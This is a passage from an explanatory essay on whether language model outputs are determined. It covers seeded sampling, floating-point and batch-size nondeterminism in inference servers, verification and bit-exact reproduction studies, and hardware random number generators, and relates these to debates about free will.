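$$P(t \mid w) = \sum_r P(r)\, P(t \mid w, r)$$

For a seeded sampler, $P(t \mid w, r)$ is always 0 or 1, because the text and the state together determine the token. The values between 0 and 1 on the left come entirely from averaging over states that the description leaves out.

An observer can sometimes work out the missing state from the output. Suppose the observer knows the toy generator's formula, and the model picks three drinks in a row with the same probabilities each time. If the picks are "tea", "tea" and "coffee", only seed 7 could have produced them. The observer can then predict that the next drink will be "coffee", and can predict every drink after that. The search would take enormously longer with a real generator, so the output would be harder to predict, but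 the seed would still determine it.

Developers also run generators through collections of statistical tests, such as BigCrush. Passing these tests doesn't show that the numbers are undetermined because, as Calude and his co-authors noted, a deterministic process can produce numbers without any discernible pattern.

### The random tape

The theory of computation has a standard way of separating a program from its random numbers. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a fixed table of rules. A probabilistic Turing machine also tosses a fair coin at each step to decide which of two rules to follow. Equivalently, it is an ordinary deterministic machine with a second tape, already filled with the results of coin tosses, from which it reads the next result whenever it needs one.

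The machine's output is a function $M(x, r)$ of its input $x$ and the contents $r$ of the second, random tape, so the same input and tape always give the same answer. If the machine gives an answer with probability 0.3, then 30% of the equally likely tapes lead to that answer.

A language model with a sampler has the same structure as a probabilistic Turing machine. The prompt is the input, and the generator's numbers serve as the random tape. The machine works the same way whether coin flips or a formula produced the numbers on the tape, so whether its output was determined depends on the source of those numbers.

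A seeded generator differs from the ideal tape in that it can produce only as many tapes as there are seeds. The toy generator has 16 seeds, which produce only 14 of the 27 possible sequences of three drinks. The network's probabilities give "water, water, water" a chance of 0.008, but no seed produces it.

The same limit applies to real generators, though it is hardly ever noticeable. PyTorch's GPU generator uses a 64-bit seed, so a model with a freshly seeded generator can give at most about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ different answers to a given prompt. An answer of 20 tokens with ten plausible candidates at each step has $10^{20}$ possible versions. At least four-fifths of these are therefore impossible for that model on that machine, even though it assigns each of them a nonzero probability.

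### Beckers's deterministic model

Beckers gives a formal version of this idea with the tools of causal modelling, in which variables stand for events and equations state how some of them fix others. On his literal interpretation, a language model is a deterministic causal model. The prompt and the tokens are variables inside the model. The randomness moves into separate variables outside it, one for each token, and the equation for the $i$-th token is

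$$T_i = g(U_i,\, T_1, \dots, T_{i-1})$$

Here $U_i$ is the outside variable, $T_1$ to $T_{i-1}$ are the earlier tokens, including those of the prompt, and $g$ is a function. ($T$ stands for a token here, not the temperature.) $U_i$ must be distributed so that $g$ returns each token with the probability the network computed for it. Inverse transform sampling is one way to do this, where $U_i$ is the number between 0 and 1 and $g$ is the rule that picks a token from it.

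The equation alone does not make the answer determined in the philosopher's sense, because it would look the same if a quantum device supplied $U_i$. Beckers's literal interpretation adds that $U_i = s(\beta)$, where $s$ describes the generator in detail and $\beta$ is a particular fact that the program uses as a starting point, such as the time of execution or a seed written into the source code. Under this second equation, the apparent randomness comes from an ordinary fact about the machine. Beckers cites the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed models of this kind for cases where randomness arises "owing merely to our ignorance of the underlying boundary conditions".

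Many deterministic models can produce the same probabilities, and Beckers shows that they can imply completely different things about what would have happened. Suppose a model answers "yes" to one question with probability 0.3 and to another with probability 0.4. In one possible mechanism, 30% of the outside values give "yes" to only the first question, 40% give "yes" to only the second, and the rest give "no" to both. In another, 30% give "yes" to both, 10% give "yes" to only the second, and the rest give "no" to both.

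Both mechanisms match the stated probabilities. Suppose the model has answered "yes" to the first question. If the user had asked the second question instead, with the same outside value, the first mechanism would certainly have given "no" and the second would certainly have given "yes". The network's probabilities don't determine which answer is right, because that depends on the sampler. This is one reason Beckers prefers the idealized interpretation.

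Beckers also doubts that anyone could use the literal model in practice, because a language model keeps no record of the steps in its computation. This is an obstacle when a service hides its seeds, but if the service lets the user choose the seed, anyone with a copy of the model and the sampling code can regenerate the numbers.

### Replaying a model's choices

Karvonen and his co-authors built a test called Token-DiFR on this idea. Customers who pay a company to run a language model cannot easily check that the company is running the advertised model rather than a cheaper, less precise version. In Token-DiFR, the company generates text with a known seed. A verifier then runs the prompt and the finished text through a trusted copy of the model to get the logits at every position. The verifier recreates the Gumbel noise from the seed, works out which token the sampler should have picked at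 each position, and compares it with the token in the text.

Karvonen and colleagues tried this on three open models, with 2,000 prompts, answers of up to 512 tokens and a temperature of 1. They report that over 98% of the tokens matched exactly. Their detailed results vary more than that figure suggests:

| Model | Tokens matching with the right seed | Tokens matching with a wrong seed |
|---|---|---|
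| Llama 3.1 8B | 99% | 76% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99% | 79% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 95% to 100% | 85% |

The middle column covers several combinations of hardware and software, all running the correct model. For the largest model, nearly every token matched when the verifier used the same hardware and software as the company. The share of matching tokens fell to 97% when the text came from a different type of GPU, and to 95% when it came from different software.

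The headline figure should be compared with the wrong-seed column, because most tokens match even with the wrong seed. This is presumably because the network often gives one token such a high probability that the noise rarely changes the pick. A match at one of those positions is weak evidence about the seed. Using the right seed reduces the mismatches for Llama from 24% of tokens to about 1%, so the seed accounts for nearly all the picks that were sensitive to the noise.

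The remaining mismatches come from tiny rounding differences in the logits, which arise when different hardware or software adds the same numbers in a different order. The random numbers are not the cause, because the company and the verifier recreate exactly the same noise. The rounding differences usually don't change which token is chosen. In the drinks example with seed 8, "tea" beats "coffee" by about 0.74, so a rounding error of 0.001 would not matter. But if the two noisy scores had differed by only 0.0005, the same error could have changed the winner.

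The sizes of the gaps mostly fit this explanation. For Llama, 99.9% of the company's tokens scored within about 0.15 of the verifier's first choice, excluding tokens that the verifier's filters removed. Filters can produce another kind of mismatch, because a token close to the cut-off may pass the filter on one machine and not on the other. In about 0.04% of cases, the verifier's filters had removed the token that the company's system had picked. A mismatch at the cut-off can leave a large gap between the two scores even if the logits barely differ.

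A verifier that matches 99% of tokens in this test could reproduce far fewer than 99% of whole answers. In the test, the verifier continues from the company's text even after a mismatch, so one difference does not lead to others. If the verifier's copy wrote its own text instead, the first mismatch would change the input to every later step. With an independent 1% chance of a mismatch at each token, only about 37% of 100-token answers would be identical.

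### Repeating whole answers

To get identical answers every time, engineers have to remove the rounding differences too. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the company Eigen Labs built for this purpose. It is meant to let anyone who disputes a model's answer rerun the request and compare the results bit by bit. The paper gives the output as a function of the model, the type of GPU, the prompt, the seed and the rules for picking tokens, which is the formula from the induction proof with the hardware added as an input.

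The system uses a pseudorandom generator with a recorded seed. It adds numbers in the same order every time and avoids operations in which the timing of different parts of the chip could affect that order. Anyone repeating a request has to use the same type of GPU and the same versions of the supporting software.

Alves and colleagues tested the system on two separate machines with H100 GPUs, using 1,000 prompts that covered summarising, reasoning and writing code. For each run they computed a hash of the prompt, the logits and the tokens. A hash is a short code that almost certainly changes if even one bit of the data changes. All the hashes matched across 10,000 runs.

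This test is stricter than comparing words, because two runs can produce the same text from slightly different logits. It also checks complete answers, which Token-DiFR does not. But the company was testing its own product. The matches are evidence about seeded sampling only if the temperature was above zero, since greedy decoding doesn't use the seed. If the runs were independent, 10,000 matches in a row would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.03%.

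None of the hashes matched between H100 GPUs and the older A100s. The logits differed by only about one part in ten million, but a change in a single logit is enough to change the hash, so many of the texts may still have been identical. This result is consistent with the proof, because two types of GPU that round differently compute slightly different functions, and each can still be deterministic.

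The team also found some variation from faulty memory chips, and dealt with it by turning on the hardware's error correction. The induction proof holds for a machine that works as designed. A fault that flips a bit in memory is another physical influence on the output, and the seed does not determine whether it happens.

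## Why do identical requests get different answers with sampling switched off, and is the difference undetermined?

Greedy decoding uses no random numbers, but identical requests can still get different answers, and a seed cannot explain the difference. In September 2025, Horace He of Thinking Machines reported sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters at temperature zero. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times.

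All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens. They first differed at Feynman's birthplace, which 992 answers gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". At most eight of the 80 versions can have "New York City" there, so the other 72 or more must differ from one another later in the text.

### Adding the same numbers in a different order

Computers usually store numbers that aren't whole in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent that places the point. One format can then hold both very large and very small numbers, but a sum that needs more digits than the format has must lose some of them. Thinking Machines gives an example in which only the brackets move:

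$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0, \qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1$$

In the first calculation, the format has too few digits to store the sum of 0.1 and $10^{20}$ exactly, so the 0.1 is lost. In the second, the two large numbers cancel first, so the 0.1 remains. Floating-point addition is therefore not associative, unlike ordinary addition, where the placement of brackets makes no difference. The same post takes eight numbers whose exact sum is zero and adds them in 10,000 shuffled orders, which gives 102 different totals, all within about $10^{-16}$ of zero.

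A network computes each logit through many multiplications and additions, so the order matters there too. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and the logit for "tea" is the sum of 100, 0.3, 0.3 and −98. The logit for "coffee" is 2.10.

If the computer adds from left to right, 100 + 0.3 is 100.3, which rounds to 100. Adding the second 0.3 gives 100 again, and subtracting 98 leaves 2.00. "Coffee" has the higher logit, so greedy decoding picks it.

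If the computer instead adds the numbers in pairs, the first pair still gives 100, but the second gives −97.7, which fits into three digits. The total is 2.30 (the exact sum is 2.6), and greedy decoding picks "tea". Either method gives the same result every time.

### How a rounding error becomes a different answer

Rounding errors in real models are far smaller than in the drinks example, so they matter only when two tokens are nearly tied for first place. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes the probabilities from one such case. In one run, the model gave "know" 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run of the same question, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so it chose "have" instead.

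Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, measured how close these ties are. They ran a small model on 100 maths problems with greedy decoding, in two number formats that round differently, and 59 of the answers differed between formats. At the token where the two answers first differed, the median gap between the top two logits was about 0.00001, and in 30 of the 59 cases it was exactly zero. In answers that agreed, the median gap at comparable points was about 5.9. Repeated runs in the same format matched to the last bit.

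Once two answers to the same request differ by one token, they usually do not return to matching. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through a Llama model one at a time, then again on a server handling several at once. The two answers to a request commonly matched for hundreds of tokens. After the first mismatch, the next matching stretch was usually close to zero tokens long.

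Yuan and colleagues tested how much this affects a model's scores. They ran four models with greedy decoding, each under 12 configurations that combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together). They repeated the tests in several number formats. BF16, a common choice for running large models, stores 7 binary digits after the leading one, or between two and three decimal digits. FP32 stores 23, or about seven decimal digits.

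The effect was largest for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers, on the 30 competition problems of AIME'24. In BF16, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 configurations, equivalent to nearly three of the 30 problems. In FP32, the standard deviation was zero. The two models that do not write out long reasoning varied by less than 2 points in BF16 on the same problems. Their answers were much shorter, which leaves fewer opportunities for a near-tie.

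Rounding can still affect a model's answers when its accuracy doesn't vary. On a larger set of maths problems, more than 90% of the same model's answers diverged at some point in BF16, and 2.2% still did in FP32. Extra digits make divergence less likely but don't rule it out, and full FP32 takes twice the memory and time, according to Yuan and colleagues.

These figures compare machines deliberately set up differently. They show how much the order of addition matters, but not why the order would change between two requests to the same service.

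### Racing threads or changing batches

One explanation is a race between threads, the small tasks that a GPU runs at the same time. If several threads add their results to one running total, the results are added in whatever order the threads finish. The instruction that lets threads do this safely, called an atomic add, ensures that every result is counted but does not control their order.

Karelin, Nakajima and colleagues (2025) adopt this explanation in *Indeterminism in Large Language Models*. They name three factors: floating-point addition that depends on order, parallel hardware that executes operations in an arbitrary order, and deep networks that amplify small differences chaotically. They call the result "intrinsic indeterminism" and think classical computers lack it. Yuan and colleagues also wrote that thread scheduling determines the order, and the Thinking Machines post quotes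 their sentence as an example of a common mistake.

Horace He begins his case against the racing explanation by multiplying the same two large matrices on a GPU 1,000 times. Every result is identical to the last bit. The calculation involves both rounding and many threads, so the two together aren't enough to produce variation. Programmers can avoid races by giving one processor a whole sum, or by having the processors combine their partial sums in a fixed order. According to the post, the usual forward pass of a language model (one run of the network from text to logits) contains no atomic adds.

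A second test multiplies one row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then in a batch of 2,048 rows. Some of the results for that row differ, even though the row and the matrix are the same. Repeating either version gives the same numbers as before, so the difference comes from the number of rows.

*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains why with a sum of four numbers, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, on a GPU with two processors. If only one request needs such a sum, the GPU splits it to keep both processors busy. One computes $a+b$, the other computes $c+d$, and the GPU adds the two results. If four requests each need a sum, both processors have enough to do without splitting, so each sum goes to a single processor, which adds from left to right. These are the two orders from the drinks example, so a request would get "tea" if it ran alone and "coffee" if it ran alongside three others.

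A commercial server batches whatever requests are waiting, and the batch changes from one token to the next as new requests arrive and old ones finish, so its size depends on the load on the server. Horace He concludes that this is the main reason nearly all such services give different answers to identical requests, including those that run on other kinds of chip.

He tested the conclusion by replacing the kernels, the small GPU programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication. The new ones were batch-invariant, meaning they add each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

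That result is strong evidence, but it doesn't quite exclude races, since the kernels he removed might have contained some. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, separated the two explanations by leaving the standard software unchanged and fixing the GPU type, software versions, number format, batch size, and how the work was split across GPUs. For most models, repeated runs then matched to the last bit, even on different cards of the same type. If races were the usual cause, holding the batch size constant would not have removed the variation.

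Cankaya also changed the content of the other requests in the batch and found no effect on the first one. Only their number mattered. Requests on different topics have the same influence on the answer, provided that they take up the same space.

The racing explanation does hold in a few cases. Cankaya found runs that differed under fixed conditions in some models whose weights are stored as small whole numbers to save memory. He traced this to one kernel that uses atomic adds, and the same model gave repeatable results with a different kernel. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recency Is the Wrong Axis*, report that one library's kernel for attention, the operation by which a network relates each token to earlier ones, made text generation unrepeatable on a GH200 chip. Thinking Machines and Gond and colleagues both claim, in some form, that every kernel in a forward pass is repeatable, and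 these cases show that the claim is too broad. The racing that Karelin and colleagues describe does happen, but they are probably wrong about how most of the variation arises.

The effect also occurs in models that generate images. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) reports that their outputs can vary with the batch even when the seed is fixed.

### What it costs to remove the variation

If the variation comes from the batch, a company can remove it by making its server add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, but this slows the server down. In the Thinking Machines test, a smaller model took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests with ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with an improved one.

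Estimates from 2026 of how much repeatable answers slow a server vary widely. Gond and colleagues measured a server that produced 931 tokens a second for 11 simultaneous requests. When one of the 11 required a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use slower kernels, and the speed fell to 415 tokens a second. Zhao and colleagues found losses of up to 74%. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes batch-invariant kernels throughout the company's training and serving software "with minimal performance overhead". This is the developer's own assessment of kernels it wrote for its own model, so it may not apply to general-purpose software.

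Other methods keep the fast kernels. Gond and colleagues let the server generate text quickly, then recompute each stretch in a batch of fixed shape. If the two versions disagree, the server discards the text from that point and continues from the last token that matched. More than half of the requests never needed this correction. Zhao and colleagues pad every batch to the same size with dummy entries, so that the GPU always divides the work in the same way. They state the aim as an equation:

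$$Y(x, s;\, \mathcal{C}, p, a) = Y(x, s;\, \mathcal{C}', p', a')$$

Here $Y$ is the output text, $x$ is the prompt and $s$ is the seed. The symbols after the semicolon stand for the other requests being processed, the request's position in the batch, and the order in which the requests arrived. The equation holds only if the output stays the same whatever values these three take. On an ordinary server it does not hold, and these three are hidden variables, which affect the answer but are not part of what the user typed.

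Their method was 15% to 324% faster than batch-invariant kernels. They tested repeatability with 32 prompts on each of three large models, and the tokens and their probabilities matched exactly. But each answer was at most eight tokens long, and the Feynman answers first diverged at the 103rd token. Their argument from the system's design is therefore a stronger reason to expect repeatability than the test.

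Batch size is also not the only hidden variable. A server may read a long prompt in one piece or in several chunks, depending on how busy it is. It may also keep the results of earlier computations in a cache and reuse them when a new prompt begins with the same words. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested whether these choices change the logits, using the popular engine vLLM and a system of their own called Vosti. For a model called Gemma 3 4B, the numbers of comparisons that matched to the last bit were:

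| What differed between the two runs | vLLM, ordinary mode | vLLM, batch-invariant mode | Vosti |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | 70 of 296 | 193 of 296 | 296 of 296 |
| Chunks of the prompt | 0 of 90 | 0 of 90 | 90 of 90 |
| Reading a text instead of generating it | 5 of 384 | 5 of 384 | 384 of 384 |
| Reuse of cached results | 3 of 14 | 11 of 14 | 14 of 14 |

With a Llama model, vLLM's batch-invariant mode produced matching logits in every comparison, so the failures depend on the model as well as the mode. A mismatch here means that at least one bit of one logit differs, which will often leave the chosen token unchanged. Still, the results in the table add cache contents and chunk size to the list of hidden variables. The cache contents depend on requests people sent earlier, and the chunk size depends on how much other work the server has.

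Vosti fixes the order of every calculation in advance. Qin and colleagues also prove mathematically that scheduling and caching cannot alter the logits, given some assumptions about the compiler and the translation between their tools. Vosti generates text faster than vLLM's batch-invariant modes but more slowly than vLLM's ordinary mode.

### Does unrepeatability make a model more lifelike?

Karelin and colleagues, who work in artificial life, the study of lifelike behaviour in machines, think the variation may be valuable. They start from an old objection to the idea that computers can have minds. A living thing is precarious because it has to keep itself going and cannot be restored after it dies. But anyone can rerun an ordinary program and get the same sequence of states, so on this view nothing that happens to the program can matter to it. The objection adds that if a machine's starting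 conditions fix everything it does, meaning cannot affect its behaviour.

Karelin and colleagues reply that the objection does not apply to large language models because no run can be repeated exactly. Each run is in that sense "mortal", which they suggest may bring the models closer to living agents and even to real understanding.

They propose a two-part test that randomness alone can't pass. A system must show intrinsic and irreducible unpredictability, and it must still respond sensibly to its circumstances. The randomness must also play a constructive role, so a system fails if someone could remove the randomness without affecting its behaviour. They say only that "perhaps" some language models pass.

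Whether batch-dependent rounding meets the condition depends on what "behaviour" means. If it includes the exact wording of each answer, rounding meets the condition, because removing the variation turns 80 different answers into one. But any source of variation would then meet it, so the condition excludes something only if "behaviour" means what the system can do.

The evidence is against them on the more useful reading. With batch-invariant kernels, the Qwen model still wrote about Feynman when asked to. Du and colleagues compared programs that a small Qwen model wrote when run in each of their two number formats. Only 26.2% of the pairs matched token for token, but 97.6% had the same outcome on the benchmark's tests. A correction that made the texts match more often did not reduce the number of problems solved.

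Rounding can change whether an answer is right. In the same work, that model answered 19% of the maths problems correctly in one number format but not the other. This would support Karelin and colleagues if the variation helped the model adapt to its circumstances, but the rounding depends on things like the number format and the number of other users, not on what the question requires.

In one case, removing the differences was an improvement. Thinking Machines trained a model by rewarding it for solving maths problems, a process that alternates between generating answers and adjusting the weights. The software for the two stages normally rounds differently. When the team made no allowance for this, the model's rewards collapsed partway through. When both stages gave identical results to the last bit, the training went smoothly. (It also went smoothly with a statistical correction for the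 mismatch.)

Karelin and colleagues support their view by pointing out that unrepeatable behaviour appeared together with the latest gains in performance. But both could result from using larger models on more hardware. Karelin and colleagues also suggest that complete repeatability might not be practical for the most advanced models. The later work on models with hundreds of billions of parameters makes this doubtful, although repeatability has drawbacks.

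A separate problem with the claim about mortality is that these computations can be moved to new hardware, whereas a "mortal" computation, in the sense Karelin and colleagues borrow, cannot. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and imitates every rounding step of several NVIDIA GPUs. It predicted their results to the last bit, including a complete forward pass of one small model. He also points out that an auditor who had the other details of the system could reproduce the computation exactly if the company recorded just one extra whole number for each forward pass, the batch size. A run that seems unrepeatable to the user is therefore one whose details nobody recorded.

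Being unrepeatable in practice seems too weak to support a difference between machines and living things. Runs on commercial services today can't be repeated in practice because the log is usually missing, but neither can a calculation when the calculator's owner has forgotten which keys she pressed.

### Is the answer undetermined?

To extend the formula from the induction proof to rounding, we can drop the seed and add the hidden variables, together with the hardware and software:

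$$\text{output} = f(\text{weights},\ \text{prompt},\ \text{settings},\ \text{hardware},\ \text{software},\ c_1, \dots, c_n)$$

where $c_i$ describes the conditions on the server at step $i$: the size of the batch, the chunks, and what the server took from its cache. Given all of these, and kernels without races, only one answer is possible. The rounding itself introduces no openness, because it is a fixed rule that turns one number into another.

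So the answer can be undetermined only if its inputs are, and the inputs that vary are mostly facts about other people's requests. When a user in Leeds sends a request, some of the requests that will share his batches have not yet reached the server. As with Mary and the starlight, the state of the server alone doesn't determine the outcome, but the complete state of the world may.

Whether the complete state of the world fixes those requests is a question about people and physics, and has little to do with language models. Suppose that libertarians about free will are right, and that a woman in Osaka is making a torn decision about whether to ask a chatbot for advice. If she sends her request, the batch grows from three to four, the server adds some numbers in a different order, and the user in Leeds reads "coffee" instead of "tea". His answer was then undetermined before she decided, but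 only because her decision was. Once she had decided and the server had formed its batches, only one answer could follow.

A similar argument works without free will. If any chance event in nature can affect when people wake up, how fast a network carries their messages, or which machine receives them, then the state of the world in the early morning doesn't determine the batches later in the day. A system needs very little to be open in this way. A lift in a busy building is just as open, since its next stop also depends on when people press buttons.

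### Where physical chance could still enter

The remaining possibility is that chance enters while the machine computes. The most obvious source is races between threads, which only a few kernels have. According to Cankaya, the order in which threads finish depends on which ones are waiting for data from memory, what the cache contains, the clock speed, the chip's temperature, and the order in which the memory controller handles requests. He calls the finishing order "effectively random". But these are all physical conditions that differ between runs, so they show only that nobody controls the order. If someone could restore them all exactly, the same thread might finish first each time.

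The outcome of a race might be open if something undetermined affected its timing, which could happen when a signal passes between components with different clocks. The parts of a chip that share a clock move in step, and their next state follows from their present one. But a GPU also exchanges signals with memory and other components that run on their own clocks. Occasionally a signal changes at almost the same instant as the receiving circuit reads it. The circuit can then hover briefly between 0 and 1, and tiny amounts of electrical noise can determine which value it settles on. As a result, the signal may register one clock cycle earlier or later, which could be enough to change the winner of a race.

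Radiation can also change an answer, without any race. A particle from a cosmic ray, or from a trace of radioactive material in the chip's packaging, can deposit enough charge to flip a stored bit. Error-correcting memory repairs most of these flips. An uncorrected flip may alter the last digit of a number and have no visible effect, or alter its exponent and make the number enormously larger, which can change the answer even without a near-tie. Radioactive decay is the textbook example of a quantum event, so this is perhaps the most plausible way for real chance to affect a greedy answer. However, such errors are too rare to explain 80 versions of a short biography in 1,000 attempts.

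Programmers can also use races to generate random numbers. A generator can run many GPU threads that update the same memory without coordination, and derive numbers from the order in which they finish. If the sampler used those numbers, a race could affect every token, not only the near-ties. Greedy decoding would not use the numbers.

To show that chance has entered by any of these routes, an engineer would first have to record all the conditions in the formula, hold them constant, and find that the answer still varied. Cankaya came close to showing this for atomic adds, since he saw the computed probabilities vary under fixed conditions. The engineer would then have to find the part of the machine responsible, by switching off the suspected kernel or comparing the stored bits with a protected copy.

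Neither step distinguishes an undetermined event from one that depends on some unrecorded detail, and more repetitions won't help. The evidence would have to come from studying the mechanism. For a clock boundary, engineers would need to measure the variation in timing and show how much comes from noise in the circuit itself and how much from ordinary causes such as a fluctuating power supply. Whether the noise is open in the philosopher's sense depends on whether it is quantum in origin and on what quantum mechanics implies about determinism.

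The last step is to check whether the order in which the threads finished affected the answer. If the machine recorded that order, an engineer could repeat the addition in every order that might have occurred and see whether a different token ever had the highest logit. If none did, the thread order made no difference to the choice of that token, even if the order was pure chance.

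## Do hardware and quantum random number generators make a model's output undetermined?

A hardware random number generator can make a model's output undetermined, but only if the physical noise it measures is undetermined and reaches the sampler in time to affect a token. The first condition depends on how one interprets quantum mechanics, and the second on how engineers connect the generator to the model.

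### From noise to numbers

Circuits that hover between 0 and 1 are an occasional nuisance at clock boundaries, but Intel has deliberately built one into its processors since 2012 to generate random bits. Electronic Design's *Understanding Intel's Ivy Bridge Random Number Generator* describes it as a latch with two stable states. The hardware repeatedly brings the latch to a balance point between them, and thermal noise, the random motion of electrons in a conductor, tips it one way or the other. A tuning circuit keeps the latch near balance by changing the charge on some capacitors in small pulses. According to Electronic Design, each pulse must change the charge by less than the thermal noise does, or the pulses would influence the next bit more than the noise does.

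The raw bits are not perfectly even, and each may be related to earlier ones. Engineers measure how unpredictable they are by their min-entropy:

$$H_{\min} = -\log_2 p_{\max}$$

Here $p_{\max}$ is the probability of the most likely outcome. A fair coin has a min-entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads 66% of the time has about 0.6. In documentation for a family of server and desktop processors, Intel (2023) rates its noise source at 0.6 bits of entropy per raw bit.

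In the next step, conditioning, the chip passes 512 raw bits, which contain about 307 bits of entropy, through a function based on the encryption standard AES and gets 128 bits back. The input has more than twice the entropy that the output can hold, so the output is almost perfectly uniform.

The conditioned bits then seed a deterministic generator, which stretches them into a longer sequence. A program can get numbers from the chip with the instruction RDRAND, which returns the generator's output, or RDSEED, which combines that output with fresh conditioned bits. RDSEED combines them using XOR, an operation that gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. Changing one conditioned bit changes one bit of the result, whatever the generator's output is, so RDSEED preserves all the entropy of the noise.

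Everything after the latch is deterministic, and Intel's self-test depends on this. Before the processor runs its first instruction, it sends fixed sequences through the generator's digital logic and compares the results with the correct ones. Any indeterminism in the numbers must therefore come from the noise source.

The chip also checks the noise itself, in blocks of 256 bits, and stops issuing numbers if fewer than half of the last 256 blocks pass. Such checks are necessary because noise sources break easily. Many generators get their bits from jitter, the slight variation in the rate at which oscillator circuits flip back and forth. Kelsey mentions in *Health tests in 90B* that the oscillators can lock together, which removes the drift between them that the generator relies on. A check can detect such a failure, but it can't show that the bits are undetermined, and neither can the statistical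 tests that developers run on pseudorandom generators.

The US standards agency NIST sets out this arrangement in its SP 800-90 series. Barker, Kelsey and colleagues (2025) explain in *Recommendation for Random Bit Generator (RBG) Constructions* that part A covers deterministic generators, part B covers noise sources and their tests, and part C covers ways of combining the two kinds of component. NIST's *Recommendation for Random Bit Generator Constructions*, a notice about a draft of part C, distinguishes the combinations by their access to noise. An RBG1 device gets its seed from another generator, an RBG2 device has a noise source it can use on demand, and an RBG3 device uses its noise source continuously. Intel classes RDRAND as RBG2 and RDSEED as RBG3.

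### Is thermal noise undetermined or only unknown?

The standards measure how hard the bits are to predict, and even fully determined bits can score high. *Random Numbers Certified by Bell's Theorem* (Pironio, Acín and colleagues, 2009) argues that classical physics contains no true randomness, because any classical system has a deterministic description and looks random only to people who lack it. If electrons obeyed classical physics, their positions and velocities a microsecond earlier would fix which way the latch fell, and the rating of 0.6 would measure our ignorance of those positions and velocities.

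Electrons obey quantum mechanics instead, but the amount of noise does not reveal whether their motion is undetermined. At the frequencies in an ordinary chip, the average squared noise voltage across a resistor is

$$\langle V^2 \rangle = 4kTR\,\Delta f$$

where $T$ is the temperature, $R$ the resistance, $\Delta f$ the range of frequencies and $k$ a constant. Planck's constant, which sets the scale of quantum effects, does not appear in the formula. A classical theory of electrons and a quantum one predict the same amount of noise, so measuring it can't settle which way the individual electrons' motion comes about.

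Quantum events probably affect the balanced latch's output, because the latch turns a tiny difference in the motion of electrons into a 0 or 1. If quantum events are undetermined, at least some of the latch's bits probably are too. Nobody can tell which ones, because ripples in the power supply and interference from nearby circuits also affect the output. Jitter in an oscillator has the same mixture of causes. Pironio and colleagues point out that even in a quantum experiment, intrinsic randomness is always mixed with apparent randomness.

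### Fixed seeds, physical seeds and fresh draws

The noise affects a model only if it reaches the sampler, and on most systems it gets there through a seed, if at all. A programmer can type in a seed, read it from the clock, or get it from the operating system, which typically mixes numbers from the processor's generator with the timing of events such as incoming network traffic. Intel's *Digital Random Number Generator Software Implementation Guide* recommends RDSEED for seeding software generators. The NIST standard also allows trees of deterministic generators, each seeding the next, so a model's sampler may be several generators away from any noise.

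There are three basic designs, and the drinks example can illustrate all of them. With a fixed seed, an engineer sets the toy generator to 7 and the picks always begin "tea, tea, coffee, coffee". With a physical seed, four bits from a noise source choose one of the 16 seeds, and the generator does the rest. With fresh draws, there is no deterministic generator, and four new bits from the noise source decide each drink. If the noise is undetermined, the numbers of sequences that could occur are:

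| Drinks picked | Conceivable sequences | Fixed seed | Physical seed | Fresh draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 9 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | 27 | 1 | 14 | 27 |
| 4 | 81 | 1 | 16 | 81 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 1 | 16 | 59,049 |

For one or two drinks, a physical seed allows as many sequences as fresh draws do. For more drinks it allows fewer, and never more than 16.

The limit follows from counting, as it did for PyTorch's 64-bit seed. With everything else fixed, each seed gives one output, and a seed of $s$ bits has $2^s$ possible values, so

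$$\text{number of possible outputs} \le 2^s$$

With a seed, the limit on the number of possible answers does not depend on the length of the text, so a longer seed only increases the length at which most versions of an answer become impossible. With fresh draws of $b$ bits for each of $n$ tokens, the limit is $2^{bn}$, which grows with the text.

For the same reason, a deterministic program cannot produce an output with more entropy than its seed. If each token carries one bit of entropy on average, the text uses up the entropy of a 128-bit seed after roughly 128 tokens. By then, typically only one or a few seeds could have produced the text, so what the model has already written determines almost everything that follows. With the toy generator this happens after four drinks, since every seed gives a different sequence of four.

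The designs also differ in when the last chance event happens. If van Inwagen's supernatural agency rolls history back to just before the noise source supplies a physical seed, the replay might produce a different answer. If it rolls history back to just after that moment, every replay produces the same answer, however long the answer is. With a fresh draw for each token, the agency could roll history back to just before the fiftieth token, and the replay would keep the first 49 tokens but might produce a different fiftieth.

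This matters for the timing requirement. If a model makes anything like a choice while it writes, a seed drawn beforehand comes too early for Kane and Balaguer. It can come too early even for Mele, who accepts chance during deliberation, because a server that seeds its generator at start-up and then runs for weeks has drawn the seed before the user has even written the prompt. (Whether a late draw is worth more to an agent than an early one is a separate question.)

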